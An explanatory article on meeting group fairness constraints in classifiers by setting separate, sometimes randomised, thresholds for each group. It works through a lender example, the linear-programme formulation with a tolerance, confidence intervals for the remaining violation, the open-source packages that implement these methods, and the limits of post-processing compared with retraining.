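# Setting group-specific thresholds to meet fairness constraints, and reporting the remaining violation with confidence intervals

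## What does a group fairness constraint require of a classifier?

A binary classifier gives a yes-or-no answer about a case, such as whether to grant a loan, interview a job applicant, or offer a patient extra care. Banks, employers and hospitals act on such answers from models trained on past cases. A model that works well overall often turns down, or wrongly accepts, people at different rates in different groups. A group fairness constraint limits these differences. It requires a chosen rate, such as the share of people who get the loan, to be equal or nearly equal across protected groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or age.

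A group fairness constraint applies to group averages, so two similar applicants from different groups may still get different decisions. Researchers study that problem as individual fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews both kinds of fairness.

### From score to decision

Most classifiers work in two steps. The model gives each person a score, a number that is higher when a favourable outcome is more likely. A threshold then turns the score into a decision: everyone at or above it gets the favourable answer. In lending, the outcome is whether the borrower repays and the decision is whether the bank lends, so every case ends in one of four ways. A true positive is a loan to someone who repays, and a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. A false negative is a refusal to someone who would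 have repaid, and a true negative is a refusal to someone who would have defaulted. (Credit analysts often call default the positive class, which swaps all these names. Here repayment is the positive outcome throughout.)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome who get the favourable decision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among people with a negative outcome. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose outcome is positive. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, depends on all three. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives it as base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR). Accuracy can therefore be high even when the TPR is low. In one of the paper's examples, only 1% of cases are positive, and a rule that answers no to everybody has an accuracy of 0.990 and a TPR of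 zero.

### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender's model gives only four scores: 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores are calibrated in both groups, meaning that each score equals the fraction of people with that score who repay. For example, 60% of the people who score 0.6 repay, in both group A and group B. Group A makes up 80% of applicants, and the groups otherwise differ only in how their members are distributed across the scores.

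| Score | Group A, per 1,000 | of whom repay | Group B, per 1,000 | of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 | 370 |

The lender approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or above. In group A it makes 600 loans, 450 of them to people who repay. The group has 550 people who would repay and 450 who would default, so the TPR is 450/550, or 0.818, and the FPR is 150/450, or 0.333. In group B it makes 300 loans, 210 of them to people who repay. This group has 370 people who would repay and 630 who would default, so the TPR is 210/370, or 0.568, and the FPR is 90/630, or 0.143. Accuracy is 75% in both groups.

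So a person in group B who would repay a loan has a 43% chance of refusal, compared with 18% for one in group A. Yet the lender's rule doesn't use group membership, the scores mean the same thing in both groups, and no other single threshold gets more decisions right in either group. The gap arises because 160 of group B's 370 repayers have scores of 0.1 or 0.4, compared with only 100 of group A's 550. It is hard to see in overall figures. When the applicants are pooled in their 80:20 proportions, the TPR is 0.782, close to group A's.

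### The three constraints

Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the decision and G is the group, where Y = 1 means a positive outcome and Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability that a member of group a receives a favourable decision.

**Demographic parity** holds when a classifier gives the favourable decision at the same rate in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b) for every pair of groups a and b. It does not depend on actual outcomes. A lender that approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B violates it.

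**Equal opportunity** holds when the TPR is the same in every group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the name with the loan case in mind. People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but the constraint does not restrict approval rates for people who would default.

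**Equalized odds**, from the same paper, requires equal FPRs as well as equal TPRs: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for y = 1 and for y = 0. The chance of getting a loan must be the same in every group among people who repay, and also among people who default.

Hardt and his co-authors preferred the two constraints that use the outcome, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Their main argument is that a perfect predictor satisfies both but can violate demographic parity. If the lender could foresee every outcome, it would approve 55% of group A and 37% of group B, which violates demographic parity by 18 percentage points. The lender could close that gap only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who would not.

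The argument depends on how accurate the recorded outcome is. *Common fairness metrics*, in the documentation for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, recommends demographic parity when the data are known to contain biases, and equalized odds only when the outcome is a good measurement of the thing that matters. If lenders once gave group B worse terms, and those terms drove up its defaults, then the lenders caused part of the 37%, and requiring equal TPRs would treat that part as given. When base rates differ, no informative classifier can meet both demographic parity and equalized odds, so someone has to choose. The field has not settled on one constraint, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the same three as the standard notions.

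### Violation and tolerance

Groups almost never have exactly equal rates in data, so in practice we measure how far a classifier is from equality. The violation is the largest gap between groups in the rate that the constraint requires to be equal. Equalized odds constrains two rates, TPR and FPR, and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) defines its violation as the largest gap in either rate between any two groups. Fairlearn computes the same quantity, as well as a ratio, the lowest group rate divided by the highest, which equals 1 at parity.

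| Rate at threshold 0.6 | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| TPR | 0.818 | 0.568 | 0.251 | 0.694 |
| FPR | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.190 | 0.429 |

The lender's violation is 0.300 for demographic parity and 0.251 for both equal opportunity and equalized odds. Which gap is largest can depend on whether gaps are measured by difference or by ratio. Here the TPR gap is larger than the FPR gap by difference, but the FPR gap is larger by ratio, because both FPRs are small and even a modest difference between them is proportionally large.

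The formula for equalized odds varies too. Benítez-Peña and colleagues average the signed TPR and FPR gaps. This causes no problem for the lender, whose average is 0.22, but a classifier with a gap of +0.2 in one rate and −0.2 in the other would score zero. The largest gap avoids this problem, so "violation" means the largest gap from here on.

The tolerance is the largest violation that the people responsible will accept. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes it in the definition of demographic parity, which requires the gap in approval rates to be at most ε. The same paper gives the ratio form with a cutoff of 0.8, well above the lender's 0.5. This cutoff is known as the "four-fifths rule" and comes from US federal employment law, according to Fairlearn. There, a ratio below 0.8 is one way to establish a preliminary case of discrimination, which a court then examines. The cutoff has no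 special authority outside that setting, and even an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still face a discrimination claim.

The tolerance depends on how much a gap harms the people it disadvantages, so it cannot be derived from statistics. It has to be set before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a tolerance that the classifier happens to meet. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the lender's rule fails all three constraints.

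### Where to intervene

Methods for reducing a violation act at one of three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting or resampling them. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a fairness term to the objective. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become decisions, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Post-processing has had the least attention: Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 341 studies, of which 212 concern in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some overlap. Hardt and colleagues point out that choosing the thresholds requires only people's scores, outcomes and groups, and applying them requires only scores and groups. A bank that buys its scores from an outside company can therefore post-process them without the features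 behind the scores or the code that trained the model. Cruz and Hardt add that one implementation works with any model that produces a score. However, the decision rule needs each applicant's group as an input.

### Three sets of data

Measuring the violation on the same records used to set the thresholds makes the thresholds look better than they are, because they equalise two rates partly by fitting chance patterns in that sample. A model's scores also tend to look too good on the people it was trained on. Careful analysts therefore split the labelled data, the records with known outcomes, into three sets with no people in common. They train the model on the training set, choose the thresholds on the fitting set, which papers usually call the validation or calibration set, and use the test set only to measure the finished classifier.

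Cruz and Hardt worked this way on US census survey data. For each prediction task they trained 1,000 models on 60% of the records, set thresholds on another 20%, and measured accuracy and violation on the last 20%. Their income data had 1.6 million rows, so the test set had about 320,000. Few lenders have close to that many records for each decision they automate.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

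Even a clean test set is a sample, and a small one can give very misleading results. The code examples in Fairlearn's documentation use 18 invented records from three groups, and the equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value. That value depends on only three people, because both people with negative outcomes in one group got the favourable decision and the only such person in another group did not.

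The standard error measures this kind of chance variation. If we drew a great many random samples of the same size from the same population and computed the same estimate from each, the estimates would differ by chance, as in the thought experiment in *Confidence intervals* (Trkulja and Hrabač, 2019). The standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. For a proportion p computed from n people, it is estimated as √(p(1 − p)/n).

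Suppose the lender has a test set of 1,000 applicants in the usual proportions, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Only repayers count towards a TPR, and group B has 74 of them. If the lender approves 42 of those, the estimated TPR is 0.568 and its standard error is √(0.568 × 0.432/74), about 0.058. Group A has 440 repayers, and its standard error is 0.018. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repayers, so halving it for group B would take four times as many repayers from that group.

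Confidence intervals, which go back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1937, turn the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval for a proportion runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives 0.455 to 0.680 for group B's TPR and 0.782 to 0.854 for group A's. According to *What are confidence intervals?*, in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), if one sampled the same population many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists as a common fallacy the reading that group B's true TPR has a 95% chance of lying between 0.455 and 0.680, because the true value either lies in this particular range or does not, and the 95% holds over many studies only if all the assumptions behind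 the calculation are correct.

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, reasoning that a large enough sample accurately estimates the few numbers involved when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. The lender's data are not balanced. Group B's repayers make up about 7% of all applicants, and one of the two rates that equal opportunity compares depends on them alone. With even fewer repayers, the interval formula starts to fail. Its lower limit can drop below zero, according to NIST's *Confidence intervals*, and with one approval among 20 repayers it is about −0.05. NIST recommends Edwin Wilson's formula instead, because its lower limit cannot be negative.

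## How do separate thresholds for each group meet the constraint?

The standard method comes from Hardt and colleagues, and most software for setting group thresholds still builds on it. It calculates each group's error rates at each possible threshold, then picks the combination of thresholds that meets the constraint with the fewest errors or the lowest total cost of errors. The lender's table of scores and repayments contains all the data the method needs. For now, we treat the shares in that table as the true shares in the population and ignore chance patterns in the fitting set.

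### What it costs to move a threshold

If scores are calibrated, approving someone who scores 0.4 is right 40% of the time and refusing them is right 60% of the time, so a lender that approves them makes 0.2 fewer correct decisions per applicant on average. The loss is also 0.2 for refusing someone who scores 0.6, and it rises to 0.8 for approving at 0.1 or refusing at 0.9.

The lender in this example considers lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid equally bad. It therefore does best by approving everyone who scores above 0.5, which means a threshold of 0.6 because only four scores are possible. A rule that meets a fairness constraint usually has to depart from this threshold for at least one group. The total accuracy lost is the number of people whose decision changes multiplied by the accuracy lost per person.

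The thresholds give these rates:

| Threshold | Group A: FPR | Group A: TPR | Group B: FPR | Group B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.491 | 0.016 | 0.243 |
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.818 | 0.143 | 0.568 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.964 | 0.429 | 0.892 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its TPR on the vertical axis against its FPR on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left corner, where the lender approves nobody. Lowering the threshold moves the point towards the top right corner, where the lender approves everybody. A better score gives a curve closer to the top left corner.

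### Demographic parity: the same quantile in each group

Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so the lender only has to pick an approval rate and set each group's threshold at the matching quantile of that group's scores. To approve 60% of each group, it sets the threshold at the score that 60% of the group reach. That score is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, where 400 of every 1,000 members score 0.1 and the other 600 score 0.4 or more.

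The change affects the 300 people per 1,000 in group B who score 0.4. Approving them reduces the number of correct decisions by 300 × 0.2 = 60, so accuracy in group B falls from 75% to 69%. Accuracy in group A stays at 75%, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 69% = 73.8%.

The lender could also have equalized the rates at 30% by refusing everyone in group A who scores 0.6. That too would change 300 decisions per 1,000 applicants in the group, each lowering the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, but group A is four times as large, so overall accuracy would drop to 70.2%. Which group's threshold moves therefore depends largely on group size.

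Equal approval rates reverse the TPR gap. Group B's TPR is now 0.892 and group A's is still 0.818, so 11% of the people who would repay are refused in group B and 18% in group A. Group B's FPR is also higher, at 0.429 against 0.333.

### Equal opportunity: the same height on each curve

Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs, and the TPR is the height of a point on the ROC plot. The lender therefore needs a point at the same height on each group's curve. This is quantile matching again, applied only to the people who repay.

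Hardt and colleagues show that when the score is continuous, so that the ROC curve has no gaps, each group can reach any true positive rate (TPR) with a single threshold. The lender's score has only four values, so a single threshold can give group A a TPR of 0, 0.491, 0.818, 0.964 or 1, and group B a TPR of 0, 0.243, 0.568, 0.892 or 1. The two groups' TPRs can therefore be equal only at 0 or 1.

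A randomised threshold can reach TPRs between those that fixed thresholds give. Suppose the lender keeps group A's threshold at 0.6, which gives a TPR of 0.818. To match it, the lender must approve 0.818 × 370, or 302.7, repayers per 1,000 members of group B. Approving everyone in group B who scores 0.6 or 0.9 covers 210 of them. The other 92.7 must come from the 120 repayers who score 0.4, so the lender approves each person in group B with that score with probability 92.7/120 = 0.773. On the plot, this moves group B's point 77.3% of the way along the straight line from its 0.6 threshold to its 0.4 threshold.

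The lender then makes 231.8 more loans and 46.4 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 people in group B. Accuracy is 70.4% in group B and 74.1% overall.

A common TPR of 0.818 gives the highest overall accuracy. Raising both groups' TPR by 0.01 from there would lower overall accuracy by 0.26 percentage points, while lowering it by 0.01 would lose 0.15 points in group A and gain only 0.04 in group B. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected loss is always a convex function of the common TPR, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Ternary search can find it by comparing the loss at two TPRs, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating.

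The result also depends on the group sizes. If the two groups were equally large, the best common TPR would be 0.568, by a margin of 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. The lender would leave group B's threshold unchanged and meet the constraint by refusing more applicants in group A who would have repaid. The objective counts errors regardless of who bears them.

### Equalized odds: a point that every group can reach

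Equalized odds constrains both rates, so every group must be at the same point on the plot. With one fixed threshold per group, that is possible only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at the two corners, where the lender approves nobody or everybody, or at a point that gives poor decisions. In the lender's table, no pair of thresholds makes both rates equal across the groups.

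Randomising between thresholds lets a group reach points that are not on its ROC curve. A coin toss between two thresholds produces a point on the straight line between their points on the curve. By mixing thresholds, a group can reach any point in the curve's convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the curve. Every group can reach the points where all the hulls overlap. The best of these lies on the upper left edge of the overlap, which at each FPR is as high as the lowest group's hull. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst limits what can be achieved for every group.

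For the lender, group B's hull is lower at FPRs between 0.042 and 0.392 and above 0.490, and group A's is lower at all other FPRs. The hulls cross at an FPR of 0.392, where both have a TPR of 0.850, and this crossing is also the most accurate point in the overlap. Up to that point, the edge of the overlap is steep enough that approving more applicants raises accuracy across the two groups combined, and beyond it the edge is too flat.

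The lender reaches the crossing in both groups by randomly approving some people who score 0.4, with probability 0.219 in group A and 0.871 in group B. Accuracy is 74.1% in group A, 69.8% in group B and 73.3% overall.

| Rule | Approved at 0.4, A | Approved at 0.4, B | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.6 | none | none | 0.818, 0.568 | 0.333, 0.143 | 75.0% |
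| Equal opportunity | none | 77.3% | 0.818, 0.818 | 0.333, 0.364 | 74.1% |
| Demographic parity | none | all | 0.818, 0.892 | 0.333, 0.429 | 73.8% |
| Equalized odds | 21.9% | 87.1% | 0.850, 0.850 | 0.392, 0.392 | 73.3% |

Every rule in the table approves everyone who scores 0.6 or more and refuses everyone who scores 0.1. The three constraints differ only in what happens to people who score 0.4.

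Because the edges of the two hulls cross, each of the lender's groups stays on the edge of its own hull, where no other rule based on the same scores can raise its TPR without also raising its FPR. If one group's curve lies entirely below the other's, the group with the higher curve has to move inside its own hull. Its members then get decisions that are more random and worse than their scores allow.

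Different rules can reach the same interior point but treat individual applicants differently. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds. They approve everyone above the upper one, refuse everyone below the lower one and decide at random in between, choosing the thresholds so that the fewest people fall between them. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose the mixture of thresholds expected to change the fewest of the original model's decisions.

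The Fairlearn library instead ignores the score for some people and decides at random with a set probability. Its user guide gives an example that predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients, grouped by race. Asian patients have the highest ROC curve, and for them the fitted rule ignores the score 44.5% of the time and then predicts readmission with probability 0.511. An Asian patient therefore has at least a 23% chance of a positive prediction, however low the score. The guide warns that this kind of randomness is unacceptable in some applications.

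### What the constraints cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced and the US Federal Reserve used in a report to Congress. They treat these scores, which run from 300 to 850, as FICO scores. The groups are Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

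Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for loans at the best rates. At that score, 82% of people did not default on any account. The authors therefore modelled a lender that breaks even at an 82% repayment rate, so that a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They compared five rules by the profit each one kept:

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
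|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for all, at which 82% repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval among repayers | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval among repayers and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval in each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the 30.2% reduction under demographic parity. The race-blind threshold reduced profit very little, but it left black people who would repay much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay. Demographic parity reversed that pattern, as it did for the lender. Within each group, the equal opportunity threshold lay between the profit-maximising and demographic parity thresholds. Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because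 it doesn't use the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers.

The percentages apply only to this setting, and a lender with a different break-even point would have a different table. The paper uses default on any account as the outcome because its higher rate shows the differences between the rules more clearly. The chance of default on a new loan at a score of 620 was only about 2%.

Even the ranking of the rules by how much accuracy or profit they lose can change from case to case. For the lender with two groups, demographic parity reduces accuracy less than equalized odds does (1.2 percentage points against 1.7), but on the credit scores it reduced profit far more. The best equal opportunity rule always does at least as well as the best equalized odds rule, because every rule that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

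### Allowing a tolerance

So far the rates have had to match exactly. Cruz and Hardt note that earlier work usually applied post-processing with this exact constraint because a simple search solves it, and that popular packages lacked an efficient way to allow some difference between the rates. They provided one by writing the problem as a linear programme, in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the variables. Solvers can quickly find the true optimum of such problems.

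The variables are one point per group, (FPR_s, TPR_s) for each group s. The objective is the expected cost of errors:

minimise c₁ · P(Y = 0) · FPR + c₂ · P(Y = 1) · (1 − TPR)

Here c₁ is the cost of a false positive and c₂ the cost of a false negative. FPR and TPR without a subscript are the rates for the whole population. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of people with a negative outcome, and the overall TPR is weighted in the same way by people with a positive outcome. With equal costs, the lender minimises

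0.360 · FPR_A + 0.126 · FPR_B + 0.440 · (1 − TPR_A) + 0.074 · (1 − TPR_B)

The first weight is 0.360 because defaulters in group A make up 36% of all applicants, and the other weights arise in the same way. The programme has two sets of constraints:

- Each group's point must lie in the convex hull of its own ROC curve. A hull has straight edges, so each edge gives one linear inequality. For instance, the edge between group A's thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 requires TPR_A ≤ 0.636 + 0.545 · FPR_A.
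- For every pair of groups a and b, the gaps |FPR_a − FPR_b| and |TPR_a − TPR_b| must both be at most r, the tolerance. Setting r = 0 brings back exact equalized odds.

Equal opportunity needs only the limit on the TPR gap. Demographic parity can also be written as a linear constraint, because a group's approval rate is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR, which is linear in TPR and FPR when the base rate is known. The solution gives each group a point. A point at a corner of the hull corresponds to a single threshold, and a point on an edge to a random choice between the thresholds at its two ends.

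The tolerance has a marked effect on the lender's equalized odds rule:

| Tolerance r | Approved at 0.4, A | Approved at 0.4, B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.05 | none | 61.9% | 74.3% |
| 0.10 | none | 46.4% | 74.4% |
| 0.251 | none | none | 75.0% |

A tolerance of 0.05 recovers more than half of the accuracy lost under exact equality. It also removes the need for randomization in group A, for which a tolerance of about 0.016 would have been enough. Exact equality requires all groups to share one point, which is usually not the best point for a given group. A tolerance lets the points differ, so each group can move back towards its own optimum. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough to put every group on the edge of its hull, and the rule no longer needed randomization.

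Group B's coin tosses persist because the lender has so few scores. With a continuous score, nearly every point on the edge of the hull corresponds to a single threshold, so a group on the edge needs few or no coin tosses. With four scores, the edge is made of long straight segments, and any point between the ends of a segment requires coin tosses. Group B's tosses disappear only when the tolerance reaches 0.251, the violation of the original rule.

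A lender that refuses to decide by chance can still use plain thresholds if its tolerance is large enough. With thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the TPRs differ by 0.074 and the FPRs by 0.095, which meets a tolerance of 0.10. Accuracy is 73.8%, compared with 74.4% for the rule with coin tosses.

### Constraints on other quantities

The same geometry also works for constraints on other quantities, such as the positive predictive value, which is the share of approved people whose outcome is positive. Under the single threshold, 75% of group A's borrowers and 70% of group B's repay. Under equal opportunity, group B's figure falls to 57% because the lender approves more people who score 0.4. A regulator or a bank might want to limit the gap between the groups as well. Equality in positive predictive value is called predictive parity.

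Predictive parity is harder to optimise because the rate it constrains is a ratio of two linear expressions. Jiang and Dobriban handle this by introducing a centre value q. The groups' rates all lie within δ of one another exactly when some q lies within δ/2 of every group's rate. Once q is fixed, the constraint becomes linear, so they solve a linear programme for each q on a grid and keep the best result. The method can impose demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. Each has its own tolerance, since exact equality in all three is generally impossible.

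They tested it on census income data and on COMPAS, a set of records from a tool that predicts reoffending. It approximately met all three constraints while changing few decisions, and its loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible. The census result deserves more weight because other researchers had found measurement biases in COMPAS and features that leaked information about the outcome. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their own experiments for these reasons.

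*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) covers a case like the lender's, with a finite set of scores that are calibrated in every group. Its constraint requires groups to have the same positive predictive value and, among the people refused, the same share who would have had a positive outcome. The paper describes which pairs of these values are geometrically possible and derives a simple post-processing algorithm that finds the most accurate randomised rule.

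The constraint can equalise any number that describes how a decision affects a person, not only an error rate. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) shows that equalising the average of such a number across two groups is still a linear programme. In the paper's artificial loan example, the two groups were equally likely to qualify, but one asked for $50,000 more per loan. Exact equalized odds reduced accuracy from 83.3% to about 79.5% and widened the funding gap between the groups to $25,384. A constraint on the amount lent closed the gap and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

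### What the software optimises

Three open-source Python packages implement versions of the method. They take different inputs and minimise different quantities, so two packages can return different rules for the same data and constraint.

Cruz and Hardt's package, error-parity, solves their linear programme. According to error-parity's *Achieve error-rate parity between protected groups for any predictor*, the user can choose equalized odds, equal opportunity, equal FPRs or demographic parity, each with a tolerance. error-parity's *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* lists separate costs for false positives and false negatives. Both are 1 by default, so the objective is the ordinary error rate, and a user whose costs are like those in the credit score study has to change them. For equalized odds, the package limits the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps by default. An option switches to their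 sum, which makes the same tolerance stricter. A comment in error-parity's *Source code for error_parity.cvxpy_utils* lists the use of several constraints at once as a feature still to add.

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer maximises accuracy under demographic parity by default. Users can instead maximise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. Under any constraint except equalized odds, they can also maximise the approval rate, the TPR or the true negative rate. The tool searches a grid of 1,000 values of the constrained rate. Version 0.13.0 added a tolerance for constraint violations, but not for equalized odds, which the tool still enforces exactly.

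The best thresholds depend on the objective as well as the constraint. Balanced accuracy gives repayers and defaulters equal total weight, however many there are of each. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises its balanced accuracy from 0.712 to 0.732 but reduces its plain accuracy from 75% to 69%. By balanced accuracy, group B's best threshold is therefore 0.4 even without a fairness constraint.

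The third package is IBM's AIF360 (AI Fairness 360). Its *Algorithms* lists three post-processing methods for classifiers. Among people close to the decision boundary, reject option classification gives favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the other group. Calibrated equalized odds uses calibrated scores to work out the probabilities with which to change decisions. Equalized odds post-processing implements the simpler of Hardt and colleagues' two constructions, which starts from yes-or-no decisions and ignores the scores behind them.

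IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) sets up a linear programme with four unknowns: for each of two groups, the probability of keeping a yes and the probability of turning a no into a yes. It minimises the sum of FPR − TPR over the two groups, so both have the same weight whatever their size. The constraint has no tolerance, so the two groups must have exactly the same FPR and the same TPR.

If the lender shares only its decisions at the 0.6 threshold, and not the scores, each group has one usable point besides the corners, and the hulls shrink. Their best common point has an FPR of 0.254 and a TPR of 0.624. To reach it, the lender refuses a random 23.8% of the people in group A whom it had approved, including some who score 0.9, and approves a random 13.0% of the people in group B whom it had refused, including some who score 0.1. Overall accuracy is 68.3%, five percentage points lower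 than exact equalized odds achieves with the scores.

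## Does adjusting thresholds do as well as retraining the model?

All the rules so far take the lender's scores as given. Many researchers expected better results from building the constraint into training or correcting the training data. Whether these methods do better depends mostly on how close the scores are to the true probabilities. When they are close, adjusting thresholds does almost as well as retraining, and the largest test on tabular data supports this. The evidence from images and text is more mixed.

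### Why the ideal score is enough

The ideal score, called Bayes-optimal, is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the lender knows about a person, including their group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier under a fairness constraint needs only this score and the person's group.

Suppose a competitor's fair classifier also uses people's jobs, addresses and spending, and approves 200 of the 300 people per 1,000 in group B whose ideal score is 0.4. Each of the 300 repays with probability 0.4 whatever their other features, because the ideal score already takes those into account. On average, 80 of the 200 repay and 120 default. The lender gets the same average results by ignoring the other features and approving each of the 300 with probability two thirds. If it matches the competitor's approval rate in this way at every score in every group, it also matches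 the competitor's TPR, FPR, overall approval rate and accuracy. So no classifier can beat the best rule built from the ideal score and the group. The argument holds for any constraint that depends only on outcomes, decisions and groups.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider every possible classifier, however its designers tried to make it fair, and every trade-off between the decision maker's gains and fairness. They prove that when the constraint is on a single rate, each of the best rules sets a cutoff on the true probability for each group. The proof works by swapping people. Suppose a rule approves some members of group B who have a 0.1 probability of repaying and refuses some who have a 0.4 probability. On average, reaching one more repayer takes 2.5 loans at 0.4, of which 1.5 go to defaulters, and ten loans at 0.1, of which nine go to defaulters. The lender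 can therefore move approvals from 0.1 to 0.4, keep the same TPR and make fewer bad loans.

Under some constraints, including equal positive predictive value, the best rule may approve people who score below the cutoff and refuse those who score above it, which critics call cherry-picking. Equalized odds can also require deciding some cases at random, because it constrains two rates at once.

### What a less than ideal score costs

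No lender has the ideal score. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage with a bound that uses the distance d between the actual score R and the ideal score R*:

d = the largest value, over all groups a, outcomes y and cutoffs t, of |P(R > t | G = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | G = a, Y = y)|

In words, d is the most that any group's TPR or FPR can differ between the two scores at the same cutoff. For a loss between 0 and 1, and for either equalized odds or equal opportunity, the best fair rule built from the actual score satisfies

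expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best possible fair rule + 2√2 · d

At any cutoff, the true and false positive rates are each off by at most d, so a group's point on the ROC plot moves by at most √2 · d. The groups can then still share a point within 2d of the ideal one. The expected loss changes by at most √2 times the distance between these two points, so it changes by at most 2√2 · d.

The bound is loose. With d = 0.05 it allows 14 percentage points of extra error, while exact equalized odds adds only 1.7 points to the lender's error in total. The bound drops below 1.7 points only when d is under about 0.006. It can also be large when thresholds on the score do just as well as thresholds on the ideal score. For example, halving the ideal score keeps everybody in the same order and gives the same ROC curves, but the halved score can be far from the ideal one.

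Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, prove a similar result for demographic parity with any number of groups and classes. With two classes, the extra error is at most twice the average absolute difference between the score and the true probability. They also show that if a score is calibrated in each group, their method finds the best fair rule derivable from that score.

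Calibration alone doesn't make a score ideal, though. A model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.55 and everyone in group B a score of 0.37 would be calibrated but wouldn't distinguish between people in the same group. The lender's scores could also be more accurate. Suppose a new feature split the 300 people in group B who score 0.4 into 150 whose true probability is 0.2 and 150 whose true probability is 0.6. Approving the people at 0.6 would raise group B's accuracy from 75% to 78% and its TPR from 0.568 to 0.811, close to group A's 0.818. Retraining with this feature helps a great deal, but the gain comes from more accurate scores and needs no fairness constraint.

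### Where the guarantee fails

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which post-processing does very badly. In one case, half of all people have a positive outcome. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, and a single feature matches it for 80%. Given the outcome, the feature is independent of group membership.

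A classifier trained only to make the fewest errors ignores the feature. It approves everyone in one group, refuses everyone in the other and is wrong 10% of the time. Because everyone in a group has the same score, post-processing can satisfy equalized odds only by approving both groups at the same rate, which is wrong half the time. A rule that used the feature and ignored the group would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be wrong only 20% of the time.

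The ideal score avoids this failure. It is 0.97 or 0.69 in one group, depending on the feature, and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other, so thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second recover the rule based on the feature. The failure occurs when training produces a decision instead of a probability, as it does when it minimises the number of errors or the hinge loss that support vector machines use.

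Restricting the model can have the same effect even when it is trained to predict probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues also consider linear models that may use very few features. The model with the lowest squared error uses the group and drops the other feature, because the group predicts slightly better. After post-processing, its squared error is 0.25, no better than chance, while a fair model from the same class has an error of at most 0.16. A credit scorecard with only a few inputs could have a milder form of this problem.

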